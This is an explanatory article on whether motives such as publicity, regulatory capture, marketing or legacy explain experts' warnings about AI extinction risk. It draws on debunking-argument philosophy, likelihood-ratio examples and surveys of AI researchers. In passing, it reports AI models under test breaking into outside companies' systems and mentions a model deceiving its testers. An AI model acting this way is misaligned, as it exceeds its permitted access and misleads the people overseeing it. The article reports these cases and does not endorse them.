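# Motives other than philanthropic money as explanations for concern about AI risk

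## Why people look for motives behind AI risk warnings

AI risk concern is the stated view that advanced AI has a serious chance of causing human extinction, permanent loss of human control or a comparable catastrophe. Prominent computer scientists and many people at the companies that build the most capable systems hold this view. Critics have long asked what people who voice it stand to gain. That argument was mostly confined to specialists until September 2026, when it reached a mass audience.

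Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned on Tuesday 8 September from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. He had worked there for four months, and before that at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, quoted his charge that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", meaning AI that is far more capable than people and helps to build its own successors. Coxon wrote that OpenAI's staff did not grasp what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood it well but raced anyway because they trusted no rival to be as careful.

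Such resignations had happened before, but this time colleagues still at the company agreed in public. Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. He replied that Coxon was right, put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%, and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* noted, though, that he called the risk from models already on sale low. Samuel Marks, another research lead at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that the more senior an AI company's employees are, the more they tend to worry.

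Coxon's post drew more than 110 million views. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, many people took Hubinger's reply as either a disastrous communications blunder or "a calculated dose of fear marketing", since Anthropic was weeks away from a share sale that might value it at $2 trillion. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported critics' claims that Anthropic and OpenAI talk up the danger to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that would favor the leading firms. Coxon anticipated the charge, writing "This is not a marketing stunt", and he had left before any of his Anthropic stock vested.

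The same Axios article concluded that the warnings should be taken seriously, because its reporters had spent months talking to dozens of people inside the companies and found them increasingly frightened. Yet it also called the warnings "impossible to validate or appraise", which is probably the main reason people look for motives. A reader who cannot inspect an unreleased model, or follow a technical argument about alignment, can still ask who is speaking and what they get out of it. The British politician Darren Jones wrote to the UN secretary-general that the debate ran from "the end of humanity" to "marketing hype", and that governments had to step in either way.

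The share sale went ahead on 19 November and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anthropic's prospectus told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but American companies going public have to disclose their risks, so the company might have included this warning even if it was not frightened. Coxon spent the day outside Anthropic's headquarters with more than 100 protesters who wanted a ban on AI that builds more powerful AI. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, found that some prominent safety researchers had by then broken with the company and regarded it as a threat. These critics were not motivated by a wish to help Anthropic sell its shares.

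### Why agreement counts as evidence

People who take the warnings seriously often point to how many different experts give them. This agreement is stronger evidence when the experts reached their views independently. Suppose a doctor reading scans wrongly sees a tumour in one healthy patient out of five. Three such doctors who work separately and make unrelated mistakes will all see a tumour in the same healthy patient only once in 125 times, so the patient should worry if all three report one. But if the second and third doctors have read the first one's notes and simply agreed, their reports add almost nothing.

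Agreement is more valuable when people reach the same conclusion without a shared source, employer, funder or social circle to explain it. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) bases much of his reply to the cynics on this kind of independent convergence. He argues that experts outside the big companies are just as concerned as those inside, and cites a survey of conference authors and some famous people.

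The most famous are Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. With Yann LeCun, they received the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for their work on deep learning, the method of training large neural networks that current AI is based on. Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the danger. Axios puts his estimate of the chance of extinction at 10% to 20%, while Alexander quotes him as saying between 10% and 50%. Bengio began campaigning publicly the same year and has warned that AI could have a "catastrophic impact". LeCun, who now runs an AI company worth $3 billion, says he is not worried.

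Alexander treats Hinton and Bengio as independent of any company. For Hinton that is true only from 2023, when he left one of the world's largest AI developers and made his warning. Their agreement may also partly reflect a shared background, since they worked on the same ideas for decades and shared a prize for them. But LeCun also worked on those ideas and shared the prize, and he came to the opposite view, so a common background cannot be the whole explanation. An outsider cannot decide whom to believe by expertise alone when three winners of the same prize disagree. Each side therefore has a reason to ask about the other's motives, and LeCun's company is as fair a subject for that question as Hinton's age.

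It is harder to tell whether less famous people who worry about AI risk reached that view independently. Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, studied how web forums, career advice, forecasting and prize competitions spread ideas among people who work on AI safety. They describe several communities that merged around the ideas of effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) uses their study to describe close-knit networks that share a jargon, rely heavily on trust and reputation, and risk becoming a monoculture. When two members of such a network agree, they may have influenced each other's views.

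A similar problem arises among the public. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, applied two ideas from economics to Coxon's post. In an information cascade, people see that many others have endorsed a belief and adopt it, setting aside their own judgement. In an availability cascade, a term from Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein, people come to find a claim plausible because they keep encountering it. Both mechanisms can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the number of people who repeat a warning is little evidence of whether it is true.

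### Grants, the first suspect

The Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord founded effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to do the most good. Its supporters gave to causes such as anti-malarial bed nets, and many came to rank AI among the most neglected dangers to humanity. The movement's main funder, Open Philanthropy, got most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and made AI safety a priority in 2016, according to Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch*.

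The grants were an obvious rival explanation for why people voice concern about AI risk, one that would hold even if the arguments for concern were bad. The money came from a handful of donors, was publicly recorded, and went to people who said what the donors already believed. In 2023 a Politico article, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Two years later David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, blamed American distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Roytburg (2025) explained in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* that Sacks was relying on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher of tech culture who had traced more than $1 billion in spending on existential risk to a small circle of donors.

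Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, replied to Roytburg that most people who fear AI are worried about cheating, bias and job losses, which are not what the billionaires talk about. That is a fair point against Sacks, because a propaganda campaign about extinction should have made people worry about extinction. Adelstein also said that some rich people believing in a risk is no argument against it. That is true, but it doesn't address the weaker, more reasonable complaint that paid agreement is little evidence of a risk.

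Grants can explain the concern only of the people they reach, though. Hinton and Bengio had made their reputations well before 2016, and a company with billions in revenue does not need a foundation's money to publish a warning. Critics who wanted to explain these warnings had to look for other motives.

### Four other motives

People gain prestige and media attention by saying alarming things, and a scientist who predicts catastrophe gets interviews that a calmer colleague does not. Frontier companies, which train the most capable general models, may want rules that are harder for newcomers to meet than for themselves. Calling a technology uniquely dangerous may help governments and their advisers keep it from rival nations. Ageing scientists may want to settle their legacy, either by treating their life's work as the most important in history or by making amends for it.

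None of these works through philanthropic grants, but they are "non-financial" only in that narrow sense. A regulatory moat, meaning a rule that keeps competitors out, is a commercial interest and could be worth far more than all the grants together. Sacks has made this charge as well as the one about donors. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means that an industry shapes rules or regulators for its own benefit. He was still saying much the same in August 2026, according to Fortune (2026).

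The September discussion of marketing concerned a related commercial motive. Calling a product dangerous also makes it sound powerful, and customers may infer that a system capable of killing everyone can also handle their invoices. Using regulation to keep out competitors requires a law, but marketing requires only publicity, so a company that wants only publicity should lose interest once someone drafts a bill.

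### Three routes from motive to warning

Saying that someone has a motive doesn't explain how the motive led to the warning. Suppose Maria Lind, a fictional professor of machine learning, tells a newspaper that AI has a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone, and that such remarks bring her attention.

Someone who warns about AI risk may be lying for personal gain. For example, she may think the chance of disaster is tiny but give reporters a high number because she has noticed that they call back when she sounds alarmed.

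Or perhaps Lind believes what she says. Five years ago she had no firm view. She made a worried remark at a conference, which led to invitations to speak. To prepare her talks, she read the papers that supported them and never got round to the others. She now sincerely believes the figure of one in ten. This is motivated belief, in which a person comes to believe sincerely what it is rewarding to believe. Other people may notice this before Lind does.

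In a third version, attention has had no effect on Lind. She settled on one in ten as a student and has not changed her estimate since. But the reporter had a list of forty professors and kept calling until one of them said something frightening, and the article left out the calmer ones. This is selection, which makes concerned people more likely to be seen, hired or quoted without changing anyone's belief. It does not affect the quality of Lind's reasons. The reader's only mistake is to assume that the other thirty-nine professors agree with her.

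Much of the quarrel over Coxon was about whether he was lying. The unvested stock he gave up is decent evidence that he believed what he said, but it doesn't show that he had good reasons for believing it. Some of the harsher critics did not doubt his sincerity or that of his colleagues. Sharp (2026), in *Some of All Fears*, allowed that AI's leaders may be "well-intentioned and sincere", but described them as zealots in an echo chamber who have their own "social and financial incentives" and are owed no deference. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, doubts that agents built on language models can become superintelligent. He guessed that the companies pursue the riskiest kind out of a quasi-religious faith in technology, since he thought they could drop it with almost no loss of projected revenue. Both critics are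 describing something like motivated belief, reinforced by spending time with other believers.

Selection is easier to document. Lichtenberg writes that Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 was nearly identical in substance to Coxon's and drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma's post on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about a million views in its first two days. Between Sharma's post and Coxon's, American opinion hardened against data centres, and AI models under test broke into outside companies' systems. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun* reports that Coxon attributed his reach to timing. He had a Wikipedia article within a day. The attention came after he spoke, so it cannot by itself have caused the warning. He might have hoped for it, though, and the next researcher to resign will know that such attention is possible.

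Most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, Nolan reports, and many from effective altruism, so when Hubinger writes that "we" believe AI could kill everyone, that shared belief is also partly a result of whom the company recruited. Marks's remark about seniority fits that account, at least for Anthropic, because the longest-serving staff joined when the company recruited mainly people who were already worried. The remark would also fit if senior staff see more of the unreleased models and learn something alarming from them. Senior staff presumably own the most stock, so the remark is also consistent with the view that the warnings are marketing.

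## How a motive can weaken the evidence of a warning

Marks's remark about seniority fits recruitment, inside knowledge and marketing about equally well, so it cannot help anyone choose between these explanations. Critics of AI risk concern often overlook this difficulty and dismiss a warning by pointing to something the worried person stands to gain.

Philosophers call this kind of reasoning a debunking argument, meaning an argument that a belief deserves less trust because its cause has no connection with its truth. Korman, in *Debunking arguments*, finds examples in debates about colour, mathematics, morality, religion and time. All of them move from a premise about what does or doesn't explain people's beliefs to a negative assessment of those beliefs. Applied to AI risk, the argument goes like this:

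1. These people would voice concern whether or not the arguments for it were good.
2. So the fact that they voice it is no evidence that the arguments are good.
3. So their agreement with one another supports nothing.

The claim that someone would have given a warning whatever the evidence is much stronger than the claim that they had something to gain from it. The Oxford philosopher Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, divides a debunking argument into a causal premise, that some process explains a person's belief, and an epistemic premise, that this process is "off track", meaning it does not track the truth. He warns that the causal premise is demanding. If Einstein had been a better musician, he might never have taken up physics or come to believe in relativity, but that is no objection to relativity. The off-track cause has to explain the belief so fully that the person's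 evidence played no part. Kahane's example of a doting mother, who would admire her son whether he did one thing or its opposite, clearly meets this standard. A professor's enjoyment of giving interviews would meet it only if there were reason to think she would have said the same things after finding the arguments weak.

If someone would have given a warning whether or not it was true, the fact that he gave it may be no evidence, but the support he offers for it can still be useful. Suppose an employee with a lot of company stock publishes an experiment in which a model deceived its testers. His stock is a good reason to check the experiment. If researchers elsewhere repeat it and get the same result, his stock no longer matters, because nobody is relying on his word.

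The conclusion about agreement follows only if each person's warning provides no evidence at all. If each warning still provides a little evidence despite the motive behind it, several together can provide more than one alone. How much more depends on whether everyone had the same motive or each person had a different one.

Even a flawless debunking argument would not show how large the risk is. Kahane stresses that such arguments can show only that a person is not justified in believing something. They cannot show that the belief is false, or that anyone is justified in believing the opposite. They can also work against both sides of a dispute at once. A reader who became convinced that every worried expert was after fame would lose one reason to worry, but would have no new evidence that the risk is small.

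### The genetic fallacy and Bulverism

A person commits the genetic fallacy by judging a claim by its origin and ignoring the reasons for it. Kahane gives the example of Karl Marx, who may have had a painful skin disease that is said to cause self-loathing. Some people have suggested that his views on alienation came from this disease. Kahane writes that even if they did, rejecting them for that reason would be absurd, and a critic would have to find a flaw in the reasons Marx gave.

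In 1941 the writer C. S. Lewis named a common version of this mistake Bulverism, after an invented boy called Ezekiel Bulver. At the age of five, Ezekiel heard his father argue that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third, and his mother reply, "Oh you say that because you are a man." He concluded that nobody needs to refute an opponent, since it is enough to assume that he is wrong and explain how he came to be so silly. Lewis objected mainly to the order of the steps. If a man believes he has a large balance at the bank, somebody has to do the sum, because studying his psychology won't reveal whether the belief is wishful thinking. If he is wrong, his wishes may then help to explain the error.

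The AI researcher Andrew Ng comes close to Bulverism in The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom*. He assumes that fears of human extinction are unrealistic and then lists incentives that might lead well-informed people to spread them. But he also admits that any particular person's motives are "hard to guess", and says this is why he usually argues about policies on their merits.

Lewis's example fits AI risk badly in one respect, because most people can't check the arguments themselves. A man who can't check his own accounts has to trust his accountant, so he has good reason to ask whether the accountant gains by exaggerating. Lewis is right about people who are weighing an argument, but someone relying on another person's word has to consider that person's motives too. Anyone who cites the number of worried experts as evidence is asking the public to take the experts' word, so the public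 can reasonably ask what the experts stand to gain.

### When the origin of a belief matters

Some causes of a belief are also good reasons for it. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, gives the example of believing that his friend Tom's new baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen. Saying "You only believe that because..." is a criticism only if the cause has no bearing on whether the belief is true.

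The philosopher G. A. Cohen thought that where he had studied helped explain one of his beliefs. In 1961 he chose Oxford over Harvard, more or less on a whim. He later noticed that philosophers trained at Oxford tended to accept a distinction between statements that are true by meaning alone, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", and statements that depend on how the world is. Those trained at Harvard tended to reject it, although both groups knew the same arguments. *Irrelevant Influences* (Vavova 2016) calls Cohen's studying at Oxford an irrelevant influence, because it affected his belief but had no bearing on whether the belief was true. But almost every belief has such influences, and it would be absurd to give up all those beliefs.

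Vavova uses an imagined experiment to separate the harmful cases from the harmless ones. You watch a short video, read some data on pet therapy for chronically ill elderly patients, and leave convinced that it works. Then the experimenters write to say that for half the participants, the video contained hidden cues that pushed them towards a particular reading of the data. They won't say which half you were in. The data would seem convincing to you either way, so finding them convincing doesn't show that you escaped the cues. There is a 50% chance that you misread the data, and you should be less confident. The experimenters could also have been influenced by hidden cues, but they have no particular reason to think so. On this view, you should lose confidence when you have evidence that a distorting influence is probable, not merely because one is possible.

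Vavova's rule is that people should revise their confidence to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken. The size and direction of the revision depend on the case. "Independent" means that they set aside the belief and the arguments for it when judging whether they are mistaken. White had been suspicious of demands for independence, because nobody can show that all their reasoning is reliable without relying on some of it, and so the demand seems to lead to doubt about everything. Vavova answers that her rule requires people to revise only when they have reason to think they are unreliable, so they don't first have to prove that they are reliable.

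A critic who tells a scientist worried about AI to prove that publicity has had no effect on him is setting a standard that nobody, including the critic, could meet. But if the critic can show that publicity probably did affect him, the scientist has to answer that evidence, and it isn't enough for him to reread his own arguments and find them as persuasive as ever.

Vavova writes mostly about people examining their own beliefs. Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, considers a listener deciding whether to discount what somebody else reports. He borrows a case from the philosopher David Christensen. At a school music contest, you think Kirsten played much better than Aksel, and the man beside you thinks the opposite. Then you learn that he is Aksel's father, and you reasonably give his opinion less weight. But if he is also a professional contest judge,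 with special training in avoiding favouritism towards his own students, it is less clear that you should discount his opinion. Ballantyne concludes that a critic has to search for things that would counteract a bias as well as things that would cause one.

He doubts that people often make this search. Psychologists have found that people see bias in others much more readily than in themselves, especially in others who disagree with them. In one experiment, American and Canadian students judged how much self-interest had biased the US president's decision to invade Iraq. Those who opposed the invasion saw more bias than those who supported it.

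Looking for knowledge that might correct a bias is particularly important with AI companies, because the same job often supplies both. A researcher who owns stock in his employer may also have spent months testing a model that nobody outside the company has seen. A critic who trusts him less because of the stock should give him some credit for the testing. His admirers tend to credit the testing and overlook the stock.

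Ballantyne adds in a footnote that a listener may discount testimony without accusing anyone of bias. A wise juror discounts even an honest expert's testimony, knowing that the lawyer will have looked for an expert who supports her client. Kahane reports a similar point by the philosopher Tim Mulgan about the "experience machine", a thought experiment used as an objection to hedonism, the view that only pleasure ultimately matters. Most professional philosophers find the objection decisive. Many undergraduates don't, but few of these doubters become philosophers, so the consensus among professionals is weaker evidence than it seems. If people who find the arguments about AI risk unconvincing seldom take jobs in AI safety, a consensus among those who do has the same weakness.

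Kahane also quotes Derek Parfit, who applied this reasoning to agreement. If evolution explains why everybody has a certain attitude, Parfit wrote, then everybody would have it even if it were not justified, so the fact that everybody has it is no reason to think it justified. Whether it is justified remains an open question. Kahane finds this too mild for beliefs that rest on intuition alone, because nothing may be left to support them without the intuition. The objection does not apply to published arguments about AI risk, since anyone can read them. It applies more to a figure such as "one in ten", because experts mostly reach such figures by judgement and cannot show a calculation that others could check.

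### Five experts and a motive

Invented numbers can illustrate how much a motive weakens the evidence of a warning. Suppose that an informed expert speaks up about AI risk with probability 0.6 if the arguments for concern are good and, because experts make honest mistakes, 0.2 if they are bad. The likelihood ratio is the probability of an observation if a hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. In this case it is 0.6 divided by 0.2, or 3, so a listener who hears one expert speak up should multiply the odds that the arguments are good by 3.

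If five experts speak up and each judged the matter independently, the listener multiplies the odds that the arguments are good by 3 for each expert, or by 243 in total. A listener who started at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, would end at odds of 27 to 1, or about 96%.

Now suppose that each expert independently has a 0.5 chance of having a motive that makes him speak whether the arguments are good or bad. If the arguments are good, he speaks with probability 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.6), or 0.8. If they are bad, he speaks with probability 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.2), or 0.6. His ratio falls from 3 to 0.8/0.6, or about 1.33, and the combined ratio for five such experts is about 4.2.

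The result is very different if all five share a single motive, again with a 0.5 chance of being at work. When it is at work, all five speak whether the arguments are good or bad. When it is not, all five speak with probability 0.6⁵, about 0.078, if the arguments are good and 0.2⁵, about 0.0003, if they are bad. The overall probability that all five speak is therefore 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.078), or 0.539, if the arguments are good and 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.0003), or 0.5002, if they are bad. The ratio is about 1.08, so the listener learns almost nothing from the five experts' agreement.

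| What might make the five experts speak | Combined likelihood ratio | A listener who began at 10% ends at |
|---|---|---|
| Only their judgement of the arguments | 243 | 96% |
| Separate motives, each with a 0.5 chance | 4.2 | 32% |
| One shared motive with a 0.5 chance | 1.08 | 11% |

When five people give the same warning, separate motives weaken the evidence less than a shared motive does, because one shared motive could explain all five warnings, while separate motives would all have to be present at once. If each separate motive independently has a 0.5 chance of being present, all five are present only once in 32 times, so when all five people give the warning, at least one of them was probably responding to the arguments.

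A dissenter can therefore make a group's warning much stronger evidence. If four experts speak and the fifth keeps silent, the shared motive cannot have been at work, since it would have made him speak too. The other four then count at their full value of 3 each. The fifth expert's silence counts against the arguments, because it has a probability of 0.4 if the arguments are good and 0.8 if they are bad. The combined ratio is 3⁴ × 0.5, or 40.5, compared with 1.08 when all five speak. Real motives can be resisted, unlike the one in this model, so the real effect would be smaller. Still, a critic who explains concern by something a whole group has in common ought to say why some members are not concerned.

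In this model it makes no difference whether the expert is lying or has talked himself into believing the warning, because he would have spoken anyway. Selection can weaken the evidence even when the expert is honest. The reporter with the list of forty professors has a better than 99.9% chance of finding at least one who is alarmed, even if the arguments are bad and each professor has only a 0.2 chance of being alarmed. A quotation from one alarmed professor is therefore almost no evidence that the arguments are good. The number of alarmed professors on the list would be strong evidence, since it should be around 24 if the arguments are good and around 8 if they are bad.

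Some motives, such as fear of an employer or of ridicule, keep concerned experts quiet. These motives make silence less reassuring without weakening the warnings that are given. Suppose they silence half of the concerned experts, whether or not the arguments are good. An expert then speaks with probability 0.3 if the arguments are good and 0.1 if they are bad, so a warning still favors the arguments by 3 to 1. But a silent expert now counts against the arguments by 0.9 to 0.7, or about 1.3 to 1, instead of 0.8 to 0.4, or 2 to 1. Five silent experts count only about 3.5 to 1 against the arguments, instead of 32 to 1.

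The figure of 243 is an upper limit even for experts with no motives, because it assumes that the five make unrelated mistakes.

### Five tests for a motive

The warnings in these examples become weaker evidence mostly because of the assumed 0.5 chance of a motive, and nobody knows what that figure should be for real people. Learning that an irrelevant factor influenced a belief often worries a person without justifying them in giving up the belief. Yarandi calls these "gray cases" in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors* and argues that they give a person reason to investigate. Someone who suspects a motive behind a warning can ask five questions.

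One way to test whether a motive explains a concern is to check which came first. If a scientist published the same worries ten years before any newspaper was interested, press attention did not cause them. Publication dates make this a good test, but it has limits. An early belief may have some other irrelevant cause, such as a novel the scientist read at fifteen, and a motive that arrives later can sustain a belief he would otherwise have dropped. Concern that begins after the motive does not prove much against anyone either. Hinton and Bengio both began to warn the public in 2023, soon after ChatGPT had shown what language models could do and had also filled the newspapers with AI, so the dates alone cannot separate the effect of the new evidence from the effect of the new audience.

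Another check is whether people without the motive share the concern. The participants in Vavova's experiment could settle their doubts if the experimenters told them what the group without hidden cues had concluded from the same data. Similarly, if company stock makes people say that AI is dangerous, stockholders should say it more often than similar people who own none. But similar people are hard to find. An outsider may be less worried because he has no stock, or because he hasn't seen the unreleased models. Outsiders who share the concern may have picked it up from insiders, or may have a different motive.

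A person who is lying for gain has no reason to keep lying in a diary, in a message to a friend or on an anonymous questionnaire, so concern that persists in private is probably sincere. Sincerity does not rule out motivated belief, which also persists in private. Private statements are also imperfect evidence because employees know that internal messages can leak or end up in court, and the people who answer an anonymous questionnaire about AI risk may be those who already worry about it.

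Giving something up to speak, as Coxon did with unvested stock, is another sign of sincerity. The investigator has to subtract whatever the speaker gained, since someone who trades a salary for fame and a book contract may come out ahead. Sacrifice can prove sincerity, as speaking early sometimes can, but neither proves that the speaker is right. People have given up their careers, and even their lives, for beliefs that were wrong. A warning isn't suspicious just because the speaker gave up nothing to make it, because most true statements require no sacrifice.

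Finally, it matters whether the speaker's demands match the motive. If a company warns of catastrophe and asks for a licensing rule so expensive to meet that only it and two rivals could afford to, its demand fits a wish to keep out competitors. If it asks for a rule that would stop its own next model, that motive is a poor explanation. But a demand that benefits the speaker can still be the correct one. A surgeon earns money from an operation she recommends, and the patient may still need it. A company also risks little by demanding something drastic when it knows that no legislature will agree. The most informative demands are those that a frightened person would make and a merely self-interested one would not, or the reverse.

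Good answers to these questions lower the chance that a motive produced the warning. If that chance falls from 0.5 to 0.1 for each of the five experts separately, each expert's ratio rises from 1.33 to about 2.3, and their combined ratio rises from 4.2 to about 62. An expert's ratio still cannot exceed 3, because that number measures how well experts tell good arguments about AI from bad ones. An investigator could learn everything about the experts' motives and still not know whether 3 is too high. The questions can also fail to detect selection, since the one alarmed professor in forty may have worried early and sincerely and made great sacrifices.

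### A different motive for each group

People with very different jobs and interests voice concern about AI, so no single motive is likely to explain them all. A critic can instead attribute a different motive to each, saying that Hinton is old and thinking of his legacy, the companies want to keep out competitors, the government adviser wants to hold back China, and the young researcher wants attention. Each of these may be true, but the critic could have found motives just as easily in almost any other circumstances. If Hinton had stayed at Google and issued the same warning, the critic could have said that he was speaking for his employer.

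An explanation that fits every possible pattern of concern gets little support from the pattern that occurs. If each of five groups may or may not be concerned, there are 32 possible patterns. A critic who has a motive ready for every pattern, and no reason to expect one more than another, in effect gives each a probability of 1 in 32. Suppose another critic risks being wrong by predicting in advance that only the groups with a financial interest in AI will be worried, and gives this pattern a probability of one half. If it occurs, it supports the second critic's theory 16 times as strongly as the first's.

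The flexible critic also has to accept that agreement among experts keeps some of its value as evidence if their motives are separate. When each motive had a 0.5 chance, five experts still gave a ratio of 4.2. The critic can't claim the much lower figure of 1.08, because that requires one motive that moved everyone together. To bring the ratio down to about 1.6 with separate motives, he would have to be 80% sure of each expert's motive. That is possible, just as five witnesses in a trial may each have a different grudge against the defendant. But the defence lawyer has to produce evidence for each grudge, and proving one does not discredit the other four witnesses.

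The same arithmetic applies to people who believe the warnings. If they explain one sceptic's calm by his company, another's by his politics and a third's by professional jealousy, they need separate evidence for each of those motives.

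## Who voices concern and who does not

To check whether people without a particular motive share the concern about AI risk, a critic needs to know how common the concern is among people with and without that motive. The largest surveys of this concern seem to contradict each other. In 2024, two teams each surveyed more than a thousand AI researchers. In one survey, over half of the respondents gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction or a comparably bad outcome, while in the other, about 3% named existential risk as their biggest worry.

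### Two surveys from the same year

The higher figure comes from AI Impacts, a research group that regularly surveys people who publish at leading AI conferences. Katja Grace writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that she led the survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2024 results came out in 2026 and cover 1,580 researchers, whom Alexander describes as mostly academics with no company affiliation. Over half saw at least a 10% chance of AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and 72% wanted safety research to be a higher priority.

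Answers varied widely in the previous round, AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). Of its 2,778 respondents, 1,321 answered a question containing the same phrase. Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean was about three times the median because a minority of researchers gave much higher figures.

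If over half of the 2024 sample answered 10% or more, the median had at least doubled in a year. But AI Impacts asked about extinction in several ways in 2023, so different wording could explain some of the rise. On another 2023 question, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of "extremely bad" outcomes such as extinction if AI comes to outperform people at every task, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).

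O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), a team at University College London, surveyed AI researchers without asking for probabilities. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, they argue that asking for probabilities treats researchers as if they could foresee the future, and hides how uncertain and divided they are. In June and July 2024 the team emailed 99,516 people who had written recent AI papers and received 4,260 usable questionnaires, about three quarters of them from people at universities and research organisations.

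One open-ended question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted the 3,718 replies by hand into 51 categories, placing each reply in up to three. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6% of replies), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk appeared in 3.4% of replies.

That figure leaves out some people whose main worry was powerful AI itself. The team had separate categories for alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). One respondent in the safety category warned that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was approaching before people were ready. AGI has no agreed definition, but it usually means AI that can match people at almost any intellectual task. Together with the earlier figure, these four categories account for 12%, if no reply was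 counted in more than one.

Some of those who wrote about malicious use may also have been thinking of mass deaths. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that few of them described a specific case. Even on a generous count of researchers concerned about mass deaths, most named a concern closer to everyday life.

### How both results can be true

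An open question shows what is already on people's minds, while a question about extinction collects an estimate from everyone, including people who would never have raised the subject. A researcher could therefore have honestly given AI Impacts a figure of 10% and told the London team that he worried most about misinformation. In the same way, a mother might say she worries most about her teenage son's schoolwork and, if asked, put his chance of ever having a serious car crash at 10%.

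But extinction is much worse than a car crash. Someone who firmly believed that AI had a one-in-ten chance of killing everybody would probably not name misinformation as their greatest worry. The two answers could be consistent, since people sometimes worry less about a danger that seems remote or that they can do nothing about. It is more likely, though, that many researchers hold their estimates loosely and came up with a number because someone asked for one.

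The London survey also found that only 9% of respondents thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, while 87% thought the benefits were greater or the two were in balance. Someone in the 87% could still put the risk of extinction at 10%, but only if they expected extraordinary benefits or didn't take the 10% very seriously. However, people who see large benefits can also see large risks. O'Donovan and colleagues cite an earlier survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Luye Bao and others, in which 41% saw both high risks and high benefits.

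The 3% figure also doesn't show that the other 97% think extinction is unlikely, because the London team didn't ask them how likely it was. Only 1.4% of those who filled in the box said that nothing about AI worried them.

Each team's choice of question is also open to criticism. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to the wording that AI Impacts used, and O'Donovan and colleagues point out that the organisation focuses on existential risk. Grace replies that people underrate her survey because they misunderstand its methods. The London team has commitments too. Its paper calls existential risks "speculative" and urges policymakers to concentrate on harms that already concern the public. Anyone who trusts Grace's results less because of her organisation's focus has the same reason to trust the London results less.

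The AI Impacts phrase also combines two fears, so a researcher who expects people to survive under the permanent rule of machines gives the same answer as one who expects everyone to die. Public estimates are ambiguous in the same way. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains that some insiders use "p(doom)", a personal estimate of the chance of catastrophe, to mean the chance of extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society. The safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has put his at 99.99%. LeCun says that any figure is a wild guess, but that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust".

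Both big surveys date from 2024, before AI agents began breaking into other companies' systems. Alexander expects the AI Impacts figures would be higher today. In a newer survey, more than half of the AI researchers covered favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, according to Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*. This supports Alexander's expectation but doesn't prove it, because a researcher who doesn't expect extinction might still want a slower pace to protect people's jobs.

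### What divides the worried from the unworried

Karanam found that about 3% of researchers named existential risk, both in industry and in universities. If working for an AI company made people talk up the danger, the industry researchers should have been more worried. In some respects they were calmer, since they agreed more often that the public worries too much about AI's risks. They were also more likely to name hype as their greatest worry (7% versus 4%).

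These results count against the idea that working in industry generally makes people alarmed, but we can learn little from them about frontier companies. The survey's industry researchers work for all kinds of firms, and most firms that use AI don't train the most capable models or stand to gain from rules about them. Also, employees who exaggerate the risk in public to help their employer have no reason to do so in a questionnaire.

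Expectations about the technology made a clearer difference than the type of employer. Of the London respondents, 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable and 24% disagreed. Among those who agreed, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their main worry and 2% named hype. Among those who disagreed, the figures were 1% and 10%. O'Donovan and colleagues describe a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, in which 76% thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. Someone who thinks that has little reason to fear losing control of AGI soon.

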